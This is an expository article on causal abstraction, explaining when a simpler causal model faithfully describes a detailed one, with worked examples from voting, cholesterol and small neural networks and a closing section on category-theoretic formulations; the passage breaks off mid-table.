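# Structure-preserving abstraction between low-level and high-level descriptions of systems, and its use in interpreting AI

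## What it means for a simple description to fit a detailed system

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed description of a system and a shorter one. It holds when the two descriptions agree on what the system does and on what it would do if something in it changed. A physicist can describe a gas by the motion of each molecule or by its temperature and pressure, and a political scientist can describe an election voter by voter or by the totals of a few groups. An engineer can describe a neural network neuron by neuron, or propose that it carries out an algorithm of three or four steps.

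A short description may correctly predict a system's outputs without correctly describing how the system produces them. For example, two calculators can return the same product for every pair of numbers, though one adds repeatedly and the other looks up the answer in a stored table. The description "it adds repeatedly" predicts the outputs of both but is true of only the first. Changing something inside each calculator shows the difference, because a corrupted table entry spoils a single product while a faulty adder spoils many.

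The question is pressing for neural networks because researchers already have the detailed description. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that every output of a network follows from known weights, vectors and activation functions, and that researchers can measure and change each of these exactly, which they cannot do with the weather or an economy. But people cannot understand a network at that level of detail, so researchers propose simpler algorithms and need a way to tell a faithful one from a "just-so" story that has no connection to the network's internals.

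*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives three uses for the theory. One is explaining trained models. Another is science and causal inference, where the data are often at a different level from the hypothesis, as in studies of weather or the brain. The low-level model is then a ground truth that nobody has in full. The third is causal representation learning, which tries to build AI systems that learn causal variables from raw data without starting from a settled list of them.

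### Causal models and interventions

To compare two descriptions on what would happen under a change, one needs a format in which changes have an exact meaning. A causal model provides it. The model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and of mechanisms, which compute the value of a variable from the values of certain others, its parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its illustration, with three mechanisms:

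- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat's doneness ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other three variables are 0 or 1. Four of the seven variables (the gas connection, the knob, the igniter and whether there is meat on the grill) are exogenous, meaning that they have no mechanism in the model and take their values from outside it. In a neural network, the exogenous variables are the inputs.

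Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable it helps to compute turns the model into a directed graph. Y is a parent of X only if, for some setting of all the other variables, changing Y alone changes the value that X's mechanism returns. If no path of arrows leads from any variable back to itself, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The model is then easy to run, because once the exogenous variables are fixed, every other variable can be computed as soon as its parents have values. For example, if the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and meat is on the grill, then the gas level and the flame are both 3 and the meat comes out well done.

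An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The simplest kind sets the variable to a fixed value, written do(X = x). Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, so that the flame burns low whatever the position of the knob. This is do(Flame = 1). The equation Flame = 1 replaces Flame = Gas level × Igniter, and both arrows into Flame disappear. The effect travels only forward along the arrows, so when the model runs again, the gas level is still 3, but the flame is 1 and the meat is rare.

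The grill is deterministic: the exogenous values fix everything else. One way to add chance is to keep the mechanisms as functions and put a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Another is to let each mechanism be a conditional probability, P(X | Pa(X)), where Pa(X) stands for the parents of X. Lorenz and Tull work with this second form, in which the probability of a complete set of values, given the inputs, is the product of the mechanisms:

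P(all variables | inputs) = ∏ P(X | Pa(X)), with one factor for each variable X that is not an input.

The intervention do(X = x) replaces the factor for X with a distribution that gives probability 1 to x. A deterministic model is the special case in which every factor gives probability 1 to a single value.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts causal questions into three kinds, arranged in a hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

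| Kind of question | Activity | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Seeing | P(y \| x) | What does a symptom tell us about a disease? |
| Interventional | Doing | P(y \| do(x)) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | P(y_x \| x′, y′) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

The notation in the last row stands for the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that in fact X was x′ and Y was y′.

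Even in the grill, seeing a low flame and producing one support different conclusions about the knob. Someone who sees a low flame, and knows that the gas is connected and the igniter pressed, can infer that the knob is set to low, but someone who makes the flame low with kerosene learns nothing about the knob's position.

The difference between doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise is less obvious. Suppose half of all headaches go away within an hour, with or without aspirin. In one model that fits these figures, aspirin has no effect and a hidden coin toss determines whether each patient recovers. In another, half of patients recover only if they take aspirin, and the other half only if they don't. An experiment that assigns aspirin at random will find 50 percent relief in both groups under either model. But a patient who took aspirin and recovered would have recovered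 without it under the first model and not under the second.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all causal models, in a precise measure-theoretic sense, data of one kind leave questions of the higher kinds undetermined. But someone who knows the mechanisms themselves can compute all three kinds of answer directly. People who study the brain or the economy rarely know the mechanisms, while anyone who has a neural network's weights does.

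### Neural networks as causal models

A neural network already meets the definition of a causal model. Each neuron is a variable, its parents are the neurons that feed into it, and its mechanism multiplies their values by learned weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network of thirteen such variables, with four inputs, two layers of four hidden neurons, and one output. The network's simple function is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The first two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Intervening on one of them means holding it at a chosen value while the rest of the network runs.

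Lorenz and Tull remark that any neural network is a causal model in a purely formal way, and that whether its variables are interesting or interpretable is a separate question. In the thirteen-variable network, neither of those two hidden neurons means much alone. Together they indicate whether the first two inputs are the same, because their values are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, but nothing in the list of neurons and weights identifies them as a pair.

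Grouping neurons is not always enough, either. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe a small network whose two hidden neurons hold the values of two inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees. Each neuron mixes both inputs, so no grouping of the neurons can separate the inputs. The neurons are still causal variables with real dependences between them, but a reader could know all of these dependences and still be unable to explain what the network does.

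### The consistency condition

Suppose someone proposes a high-level model, with fewer and more meaningful variables, as a description of a low-level model such as the full network. The abstraction map, τ, translates low-level states into high-level states, and the intervention map, ω, translates low-level interventions into the corresponding high-level ones. The consistency condition requires that running the low-level model and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the high-level model.

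```
low-level intervention  ----- ω ----->  high-level intervention
          |                                        |
   run the low-level                       run the high-level
         model                                   model
          |                                        |
          v                                        v
  low-level outcome     ----- τ ----->    high-level outcome
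```

Two routes lead from the top left corner of the square to the bottom right, and they must arrive at the same outcome. In symbols, write L_i for the low-level model under an intervention i, H for the high-level model, and Run for the values that a model's variables take when it runs. The condition is then

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)), for every intervention i that ω covers.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) introduced a condition of this form for probabilistic models in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. In their version, both routes end in a probability distribution. Leaving the system alone counts as an intervention, so the models must also agree about what actually happens. As Geiger and colleagues put it in their paper on computational explanation, models that satisfy the condition agree on hypothetical statements as well as factual ones.

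*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with 99 voters and two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, each advertisement and the vote total. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, replaces the 99 votes with three group totals, and records only who won instead of the overall total. τ adds up the votes within each group, and ω leaves interventions on the advertisements unchanged. If one advertisement airs and the other does not, adding up the 99 votes by group in the low-level model gives the same probabilities for the group totals as using the high-level model directly.

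The example works only because it restricts interventions to the advertisements. Forcing voter 3 to vote in favour has no clear counterpart among the group totals. Formal definitions of abstraction differ mainly in which interventions they require the two models to agree on.

A summary variable can look as natural as the group totals and still fail. Doctors once considered total cholesterol an important variable in the risk of heart disease, but diet experiments gave contradictory results. In some, a higher total made heart disease more likely, and in others it made it less likely. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease according to the medical consensus they cite, and HDL, which protects against it. If one diet raises LDL and another raises HDL by the same amount, both are the same intervention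 on total cholesterol. The high-level model therefore predicts the same effect on heart disease for both diets, while the low-level model predicts that the first raises the risk and the second lowers it.

A new mechanism for heart disease can't repair this, because the problem is that τ merges states with different consequences. Beckers and Halpern warn more generally against clustering X, Y and Z into X + Y + Z if settings with equal sums lead to different outcomes. In a population where LDL and HDL happened to rise and fall together, total cholesterol might predict heart disease quite well, but it would still be a bad guide to the effects of a change in diet.

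### A network that adds three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduce their method with a network that adds three numbers. A smaller variant shows the difficulty in a form that anyone can check by hand. The network has inputs a, b and c and two hidden neurons,

h1 = a + b + c and h2 = a + b − c,

and its output is a copy of h1. The proposed algorithm is one that a person might use: compute S = a + b, then compute S + c.

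| Inputs (a, b, c) | h1 | h2 | Output of the network | S | Output of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 15 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| (2, 0, 5) | 7 | −3 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

The outputs agree in these rows and, by elementary algebra, on every other input, so further test cases would provide no new information. But the network's outputs also match those of an algorithm that computes b + c and then adds a, one that computes a + c first, and one that adds all three numbers in a single step. Matching outputs therefore do not prove that the network computes a + b as an intermediate step.

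Inspecting the hidden neurons does not settle the question. Neither equals a + b, but their average does, since (h1 + h2)/2 = a + b. A probe, a small model trained to read a quantity off a network's activations, would therefore recover S without error. That is evidence of the seeing kind. A quantity can be perfectly legible at a place in the network that has no influence on the output. Geiger and colleagues construct such a case in the appendix to their 2021 paper, in which one neuron holds the sum of the first two inputs, another holds the sum of all three, and only the second feeds the output. In the present network, too, the probe relies on h2, which does not feed the output.

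The algorithm predicts the effects of changing its variables, as well as its ordinary outputs. On the inputs (1, 2, 3) it returns 6, and under do(S = 9) it returns 9 + 3 = 12. The algorithm that starts from b + c has no variable S, so it makes no such prediction. The network has no variable named S either. To test the network against the prediction of 12, we first have to choose τ, which determines the value of S that a pair (h1, h2) stands for, and ω, which determines which change to the two neurons counts as setting S to 9.

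## Stating the claim: which interventions the two models must agree on

In the network that adds three numbers, changes that give the two hidden neurons the same average can produce different outputs. Without intervention, the average equals a + b, so let τ define S = (h1 + h2)/2, and let ω map every change that makes the average 9 to do(S = 9). On the inputs (1, 2, 3), the algorithm then predicts 12. Setting the neurons to (12, 6) gives 12, but setting them to (9, 9) gives 9, because the output copies h1.

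Whether the network computes a + b and then adds c therefore depends on which changes count as setting S. The algorithm is right every time if ω covers only the pairs (9 + c, 9 − c), where c is the third input, but it is usually wrong if ω covers every pair with an average of 9. A claim that a high-level model fits a network must specify the interventions on which the two have to agree.

### Exact transformation

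The weakest definition in common use is exact transformation, the probabilistic form of the consistency condition that Rubenstein and colleagues introduced. The modeller chooses a set of interventions for each model, I_L for the low-level one and I_H for the high-level one. Write P_L(i) for the distribution over low-level states under an intervention i, and τ(P_L(i)) for its translation into high-level states. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if some ω satisfies

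τ(P_L(i)) = P_H(ω(i)), for every i in I_L,

and meets two further requirements. It must be surjective, meaning that every intervention in I_H is the counterpart of at least one in I_L, so that the high-level model contains no intervention that nobody could carry out. It must also preserve order: if a low-level intervention j does everything that i does and more, then ω(j) must include everything that ω(i) does.

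Without the order requirement, ω could map no intervention on the low-level system to an intervention on the high-level model. For example, let X1 vary at random, let X2 always equal −X1, and let X3 be X1 + X2 plus some noise. The high-level model replaces X1 and X2 with their sum, Y1, which has the same distribution as X1 when nobody intervenes. In the low-level system without intervention, the sum is always 0, which matches the high-level model under do(Y1 = 0). Setting X2 to 0 gives the sum the same distribution as X1, which matches the high-level model without intervention. An ω that pairs them this way satisfies the equation, but the order requirement excludes it. Since do(X2 = 0) adds to the empty intervention, ω would have to map it to an intervention that includes do(Y1 = 0), but this ω maps it to no intervention.

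If one model is an exact transformation of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is an exact transformation of the third. A researcher can therefore go from neurons to groups of neurons to an algorithm, checking each step separately.

### Why Beckers and Halpern wanted more

Beckers and Halpern found this definition too permissive, and they gave three kinds of example.

One kind exploits the probabilities. Take any two unrelated models, such as the gas grill and an election. Let doing nothing be the only intervention on either list, and in each model give probability 1 to a single setting of the exogenous variables, so that only one outcome ever occurs. A τ that sends every state of the grill to the one election result satisfies the equation, and a similar τ works in the other direction. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern respond by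 requiring that every distribution over the low-level exogenous variables have a matching high-level one. They prove that this amounts to having a second translation, τ_U, for the exogenous variables alone, with

τ(Run(L_i, u)) = Run(H_ω(i), τ_U(u)), for every i in I_L and every exogenous setting u.

Probabilities no longer appear. In a neural network, u is the input, so the two models must agree on every input, not just on average.

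Another kind of example relies on the freedom to choose ω. Suppose two models each have binary variables X1 and X2. In one, X2 copies X1. In the other, the two are independent. The copying model allows only interventions on X1, and the independent model allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. If ω pairs do(X1 = x) with do(X1 = x, X2 = x) and τ changes nothing, the models agree under every allowed intervention because both variables always end up at x, even though X1 affects X2 only in the copying model.

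The remaining kind gives the high-level model more detail than the low-level one. It adds a switch that is on in every state τ can produce. When the switch is off, the high-level model can behave in any way, and no comparison with the low-level model will reveal that behavior.

### Deriving ω from τ

Beckers and Halpern's solution is to take the choice of ω away from the modeller. Given a low-level intervention do(X = x), collect every low-level state in which X = x and translate them all with τ. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which some Y = y, then do(Y = y) is the counterpart:

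ω_τ(do(X = x)) = do(Y = y) if τ({low-level states with X = x}) = {high-level states with Y = y}.

A low-level intervention has a high-level counterpart only if it leaves each high-level variable with either one possible value or its full range. Among the 99 voters, forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no counterpart, because the first group's count can still be anything from 1 to 33, which is neither one value nor the full range from 0 to 33. Fixing all 33 votes in the group leaves one possible count and doesn't limit anything else, so its counterpart is setting the group total.

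A high-level model is a τ-abstraction of a low-level one if (1) τ maps onto all high-level states, (2) some τ_U that maps onto all high-level exogenous settings satisfies the equation above, and (3) I_H is exactly the set of interventions that ω_τ assigns to those in I_L. The first condition rules out the hidden switch. The third rules out matching the copying model with the independent one, because when τ changes nothing, ω_τ changes nothing either, so do(X1 = x) can only correspond to itself.

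Strong abstraction also removes the modeller's choice of I_L. It requires I_L to contain every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart, and those counterparts to include every possible intervention on the high-level model. Beckers and Halpern give two reasonable descriptions that do not meet these requirements.

In one example, the low-level model records an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and the high-level model records its kinetic energy, ½mv², and potential energy, 9.81mh. Fixing the mass at 2 kilograms still leaves every combination of energies possible, for suitable v and h, so ω_τ translates this intervention as doing nothing to the high-level model. But changing the mass of a moving object changes its energy. The high-level model becomes a τ-abstraction if the modeller allows only interventions that set all three low-level quantities together.

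The other is a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, with one high-level variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. These halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. Setting the upper count to 5,000 should leave the left count free to take any value, including 0, but no picture has an entirely black upper half and no black pixels on the left. The high-level model therefore allows interventions that no change to the pixels can produce. It is still a τ-abstraction for interventions that set both counts together.

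Both descriptions have uses, and Beckers and Halpern say that the weaker definitions are the right ones for some applications. But in these descriptions one cannot adjust every high-level variable on its own, which one would want to do with the steps of an algorithm.

### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction is strong abstraction with a restriction on the form of τ. Each high-level variable Y_k has its own group of low-level variables, Z_k, and no variable belongs to two groups. Variables outside all the groups are ignored. τ then splits into one function per group:

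τ(low-level state) = (τ_1(z_1), …, τ_n(z_n)).

When Geiger and colleagues applied these definitions to neural networks in 2021, they noted that the component functions τ_1, …, τ_n determine τ. These functions also determine ω. *Causal Abstraction*, also by Geiger and colleagues, defines ω only for interventions that set whole groups, and ω maps do(Z_k = z_k) to do(Y_k = τ_k(z_k)).

When groups of low-level variables overlap, ω_τ can translate an intervention as doing nothing even though it changes the high-level probabilities. Let X1, X2 and X3 be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let the high-level variables be "X1 or X3" and "X2 or X3". Setting X3 to 0 leaves all four high-level combinations possible, so ω_τ translates this intervention as doing nothing. But the intervention raises the probability that both high-level variables are 0 from 1/8 to 1/4. Beckers and Halpern conjectured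 that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. Englberger and Dhami, in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), give examples that they describe as strong but not constructive, while Lorenz and Tull treat the conjecture as still open.

Authors define "strong" abstraction differently. Beckers and Halpern consider only low-level interventions that set variables to fixed values. Lorenz and Tull also allow interventions that alter a combination of variables, and under their definition a strong abstraction need not divide the low-level variables into groups. One example is the network whose two hidden neurons hold a rotated copy of the inputs. Constructive abstraction excludes this network as it stands, but would allow it after a change of coordinates.

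### The petition

The 99 voters are a complete example of a constructive abstraction. In Lorenz and Tull's version, they vote on a petition, which passes if more than 49 people support it. Each vote X1, …, X99 (1 for yes, 0 for no) depends on the two advertisements and on that voter's own disposition, which is an exogenous variable. T is the total number of yes votes. The groups and component functions are as follows.

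| High-level variable | Low-level group | Component of τ |
|---|---|---|
| G1, from 0 to 33 | X1 to X33 | number of yes votes |
| G2, from 0 to 33 | X34 to X66 | number of yes votes |
| G3, from 0 to 33 | X67 to X99 | number of yes votes |
| T′, 0 or 1 | T | 1 if T > 49, otherwise 0 |
| A1 and A2 | the same two advertisements | no change |

ω sends an intervention that fixes all 33 votes in the first group to do(G1 = g), where g is the number of yes votes among them. It treats the other groups in the same way, and it sends do(T = t) to do(T′ = 1) if t > 49 and to do(T′ = 0) otherwise.

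The high-level intervention do(G1 = 20) corresponds to 573,166,440 different low-level interventions, one for each way to choose 20 yes voters out of 33. To check consistency, we pick any one of them and fix the advertisements and everyone's dispositions. The other two groups then cast some numbers of yes votes, g2 and g3.

- Running the low-level model gives T = 20 + g2 + g3. Translating the result gives the counts 20, g2 and g3, with T′ = 1 if 20 + g2 + g3 > 49.
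- Translating first gives do(G1 = 20). The high-level model computes the same g2 and g3 from the same advertisements and dispositions, and then sets T′ = 1 if 20 + g2 + g3 > 49.

Both routes give the same result, whichever 20 people in the first group vote yes. The petition passes if the other groups cast 30 yes votes and fails if they cast 29. The routes match because, in the low-level model, the first group's votes affect only the total, and they affect it only through the number of yes votes. The same reasoning applies to interventions on the other groups, or on several groups together.

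However, the high-level model is less compact than it looks. Computing G1 when nobody intervenes on it requires information about how each of the 33 voters would respond to the advertisements, so the group's exogenous variable has to include all 33 dispositions. The abstraction simplifies only what happens after people have voted.

Now let voter 1 count double, so that T = 2·X1 + X2 + … + X99, and keep everything else the same, including the threshold. Suppose the other two groups cast 29 yes votes in total.

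| Yes voters in the first group | G1 | Added to T by the group | T | Petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, including voter 1 | 20 | 21 | 50 | passes |
| 20 people, not including voter 1 | 20 | 20 | 49 | fails |

Of the 573,166,440 ways to make the count 20, 347,373,600 include voter 1 and 225,792,840 do not. All of them translate to do(G1 = 20), so "set the group count to 20" no longer describes an intervention with a definite effect, yet the high-level model has only one result for it.

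Averaging over the possibilities doesn't solve the problem. A campaigner who picks the 20 at random will include voter 1 with probability 20/33, and so will see the petition pass about 61 percent of the time. One who always starts with the most influential voter will see it pass every time. Both would report these results as the effect of a count of 20. Changing τ repairs the abstraction. If G1 is the number of votes cast, with voter 1's counted twice, then T again depends on the group only through G1, and the consistency check succeeds.

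### Total cholesterol

Total cholesterol has the same defect as the group count with an unequal voter. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2023) quantifies the defect in a simplified model inspired by the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. LDL and HDL are each either low (0) or high (1). A person gets heart disease exactly when LDL is high and HDL is low, except that chance reverses the result in 10 percent of cases.

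| Intervention | Total (LDL + HDL) | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| do(LDL = 1, HDL = 0) | 1 | 0.9 |
| do(LDL = 0, HDL = 1) | 1 | 0.1 |

A high-level model consistent with both interventions would have to assign heart disease a probability of both 0.9 and 0.1 under do(Total = 1).

Xia and Bareinboim call the general requirement the abstract invariance condition. If τ gives two low-level states the same translation, then for every exogenous setting, the mechanisms of each group must return values with the same translation from either state. They prove that this is the condition for a suitable high-level model to exist, provided the low-level model may be replaced with another that gives the same answers to all observational, interventional and counterfactual questions. Total cholesterol breaks the condition, but in this model the difference, LDL − HDL, satisfies it. The difference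 merges only the states in which LDL and HDL are both low or both high, and the probability of heart disease is 0.1 in each. Xia and Bareinboim caution that more realistic, continuous quantities would have to be grouped more carefully.

*Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) gives a similar rule for merging levels of a treatment, such as two doses of a drug. The merged model is a constructive abstraction if each individual would have the same outcome at either level. Equal average outcomes would not be enough, since one dose might help the people the other harms.

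Sums and averages can work under the right conditions. Rubenstein and colleagues consider n causes and m effects, where each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise, and replace them with the average cause and the average effect. The transformation is exact if every cause has the same total weight, a, across all the effects, and if interventions set all the causes together, all the effects together, or both. The average effect is then na/m times the average cause, plus noise. LDL and HDL fail the equal-weight condition because their weights have opposite signs.

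### Interchange abstraction

Constructive abstraction requires agreement for every value that a group of variables could take. In a neural network many of those values never occur, since no input produces them. Interchange abstraction, in Lorenz and Tull's terminology, keeps the separate groups and the component functions but tests only values that the network itself produces. Let x be the input on which the network runs, and x′ a second input. Write Z(x′) for the value that the group Z takes when the network runs on x′, and Y(τ(x′)) for the value of the corresponding high-level variable on the translation of x′. The condition is

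τ(Run(L_do(Z = Z(x′)), x)) = Run(H_do(Y = Y(τ(x′))), τ(x)), for all inputs x and x′.

The full definition also covers several groups at once, each with its own second input.

The adding network fails this test if its two hidden neurons together stand for S. When the network runs on (1, 2, 3) with those neurons set to 15 and 3, the values they take on (4, 5, 6), it outputs 15. The algorithm adds S = 9 from (4, 5, 6) to c = 3 from (1, 2, 3) and outputs 12.

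Other networks pass but fail the constructive version. Suppose a network stores its input in two neurons, p and q, and has two outputs, one copying p and the other copying q. The high-level model has a single variable, S, which both outputs copy. On every input p = q, so replacing both neurons' values with their values from another input always gives two equal outputs, as the high-level model predicts. But setting p to 0 and q to 5 gives outputs of 0 and 5, which no value of S produces. Whether this counts against the explanation depends on its purpose. The high-level model correctly describes every state the network can reach by itself, but not the states where p and q differ, which someone could create by editing the network's activations.

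### Agreement on single questions and on counterfactuals

Xia and Bareinboim take a different approach, in which the two models may agree on some questions and not on others. Let Q be the probability of some low-level event that has a high-level counterpart y. The high-level model is Q-τ consistent with the low-level one if

Σ P_L(y_L) = P_H(y), where the sum runs over all low-level outcomes y_L that τ translates to y.

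The events can be observational, interventional or counterfactual, and a counterfactual event can combine what would happen under several interventions. The variables in Q must form whole groups, because a question about part of a group cannot be translated.

Their main example is a study of a cancer drug given in two doses. Wealthier patients are more likely to take both doses, and the drug works only for them. Among patients who take both doses, 85.3 percent recover, but if everyone had to take both, only 50 percent would. The high-level model merges the two doses into one variable, "treated", and omits wealth. Its mechanism for recovery reproduces the observed frequencies, so it agrees with the low-level model on every observational question. Under do(treated = 1), however, it still predicts that 85.3 percent recover, when the correct figure is 50 percent. An insurer could use the model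 to forecast recoveries under current habits, but a health service that used it to plan giving everyone the full course would overestimate how many patients would recover.

Two models can likewise agree on all interventions but disagree on counterfactuals. The two models of aspirin from the previous section agree on every interventional question when τ changes nothing, but they disagree on whether a patient who took aspirin and recovered would have recovered without it. Counterfactual abstraction requires agreement on every counterfactual question, so it excludes this pair.

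Whether constructive abstraction guarantees agreement on counterfactuals depends on how it is defined. Beckers and Halpern's definition does guarantee it, because they compare the models separately for each exogenous setting, and that setting determines what would happen under every intervention. Xia and Bareinboim prove a partial converse. If two models agree on all translated counterfactuals, then each has an equivalent model with the same counterfactual probabilities, and one of these equivalents is a constructive abstraction of the other. Lorenz and Tull allow mechanisms to be conditional probabilities, so two models can agree on interventions but disagree on counterfactuals. They therefore define counterfactual abstraction separately, for models in which all chance enters through the exogenous variables. The distinction makes no difference for a neural network with no internal randomness,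 because the input determines the result of every intervention.

### Choosing the list

Lorenz and Tull observe that an abstraction is only as strong as the set of interventions for which it holds. But the largest possible set is not always the best. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with a window and two light bulbs, in which someone can remove the bulbs but cannot reach the switch or cover the window. A model for that person needs only interventions that remove bulbs. Similarly, a model for a campaign manager who can buy advertisements but not votes can leave out interventions on individual votes.

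A shorter list of interventions also allows a smaller high-level model. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a model without cycles, one can drop any variable that nobody intervenes on and still have an exact transformation, as long as the exogenous variables are allowed to be correlated. Each intervention added to the list may force the high-level model to keep a distinction it could otherwise drop.

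The predictions people will make with an explanation should determine which interventions the two models must agree on. For neural networks, practical limits can't determine this, because researchers can set any activation to any value. If the models are required to agree only on changes of input, the claim is only about outputs. Interchange interventions support claims about how the parts of a network interact in states it reaches by itself. Someone who plans to steer a network by setting its activations to new values needs the models to agree on those values too, which interchange tests don't establish.

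Researchers should also fix the list of interventions before running the tests. Removing every intervention that fails can make almost any high-level model pass, and the resulting match may be as empty as the one between the grill and the election. A restriction is easier to defend if researchers can justify it without referring to the results and if they narrow their claim accordingly.

The adding network fails the interchange test in general, but it passes whenever the two inputs share the same third number. Giving it the neuron values from (4, 5, 3) while it runs on (1, 2, 3) sets them to (12, 6), and the output is 12, as the algorithm predicts. These exchanges shift both neurons by the same amount, which changes a + b but not c. Passing the restricted test therefore supports the narrower claim that shifting both neurons equally acts as a change to a + b, but not the claim that the neurons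 hold only a + b. They also hold c, since (h1 − h2)/2 = c, which is why taking their values from (4, 5, 6) gave 15 instead of 12.

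## Writing the claim as a diagram: categories, functors and natural transformations

Exact transformation, constructive abstraction and interchange abstraction all require the consistency condition to hold, but for different interventions. A family of translations that meets this condition is a natural transformation in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. When a claim of abstraction is written in this form, one proof can cover many definitions, and much of the proof consists of redrawing a diagram.

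### Processes as matrices

A category consists of objects and processes that lead from one object to another. If one process leads from X to Y and another from Y to Z, the category also contains the process that runs both in sequence. For causal models whose variables have finitely many values, Lorenz and Tull use a category called FStoch. Its objects are finite sets of values. A process f from X to Y is a stochastic matrix, which is a table with a row for each x in X and a column for each y in Y. The entry f(y | x) is the probability of y given x, so every row adds up to 1.

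Running f and then g means multiplying the matrices:

(g ∘ f)(z | x) = Σ g(z | y) f(y | x), summed over all y.

Two processes can also run side by side without influencing each other, and then their probabilities multiply:

(f ⊗ g)(w, z | x, y) = f(w | x) g(z | y).

A process with no input has only one row, so it is simply a probability distribution.

A string diagram shows each process as a box and each object as a wire. Lorenz and Tull draw theirs from bottom to top, so a box runs after the boxes that feed into it from below. Boxes next to each other run in parallel. Sliding a box along its wires doesn't change the matrix the diagram represents.

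Causal models need two more processes, because a variable may influence several others or none. Copying turns x into the pair (x, x), and discarding throws x away. A Markov category is a category with sequential and parallel composition in which every object has these two processes and they obey a few rules. For example, discarding one of two copies leaves the original. Running a process and then discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. In FStoch, this means that each row adds up to 1.

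Running a process once and copying its output is not always the same as copying its input and running the process separately on each copy. If someone tosses a fair coin and copies the result, the two copies always agree, but if they toss two fair coins, the results agree only half the time. The two procedures are equivalent exactly when the process is deterministic. In FStoch, the deterministic processes are ordinary functions, and abstraction maps have to be of this kind.

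### A causal model as a functor

The diagram of a causal model has a box for each variable X that has a mechanism, with the parents of X entering at the bottom and X leaving at the top. All the diagrams built from these boxes, together with copying and discarding, form their own Markov category, which Fritz and Liang (2023) construct explicitly. Each box has a name but does not yet specify any probabilities.

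A causal model assigns a finite set to each wire and a stochastic matrix to each box, and the matrix of every larger diagram follows by composition. A map from one category to another that respects composition in this way is a functor. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, treat the diagrams as syntax and the matrices as semantics, and use a functor to interpret the diagrams as matrices.

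They apply the method to the effect of smoking on cancer when a common cause influences both. In a simple version of such a model, with plus signs for copying, the diagrams look like this:

```
  Without intervention               Under do(S)

   S         C                       S         C
   |         |                       |         |
   |     [cancer]                    |     [cancer]
   |      |    |                     |      |    |
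   +------+    |                     +------+    |
   |           |                     |           |
[smoking]      |                     s           |
   |           |                                 |
   +-----+-----+                                 |
         |                                       |
      [cause]                                 [cause]
```

An intervention on smoking cuts out the smoking box and leaves the wire S open at the bottom, as a new input. The copy of the common cause that used to enter the box now ends in a discard, and the rule about discarding a copy removes it from the drawing. If u stands for the common cause, the diagram on the right gives

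P(c | do(s)) = Σ P(u) P(c | s, u), summed over all u.

To illustrate the cut with invented numbers, suppose half the population has the cause, and 80 percent of people with it smoke, compared with 20 percent of people without it. The probability of cancer is 0.1, plus 0.1 if a person smokes and 0.2 if they have the cause. Cancer then affects 36 percent of smokers and 14 percent of non-smokers, a difference of 22 percentage points. After the cut, the figures are 30 and 20 percent, so smoking itself accounts for only 10 points.

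Jacobs and colleagues express this surgery as a functor from the category of diagrams to itself, so one can cut first and fill in the numbers later. Sometimes the diagram alone answers a causal question. In the gas grill, cutting out the flame's box leaves the gas level with nothing to influence. If we ask only about the meat, the gas level ends in a discard, so its box disappears, along with the knob and the gas connection. Once someone sets the flame directly, neither the knob nor the gas connection can affect the meat, whatever numbers the boxes contain. *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) uses the discard rule to prove more generally that discarding one outcome of an intervention leaves the effect of the same intervention on the other outcomes.

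### Natural transformations, and a matrix with three states

Suppose two functors, L and H, both assign matrices to the same diagrams. A natural transformation from L to H gives each object A a process τ_A from L(A) to H(A) such that, for every process f from A to B,

τ_B ∘ L(f) = H(f) ∘ τ_A.

This is the consistency condition again, with f in place of an intervention. When there are several wires, τ must act on each one separately. If the equation holds for each box, it holds for every diagram built from those boxes, because we can move τ up through the diagram one box at a time. We can also move τ past copies because it is deterministic.

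The smallest interesting case has one box. Let X and Y each have the values 1, 2 and 3, and let the following matrix give Y from X.

| X | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Y = 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
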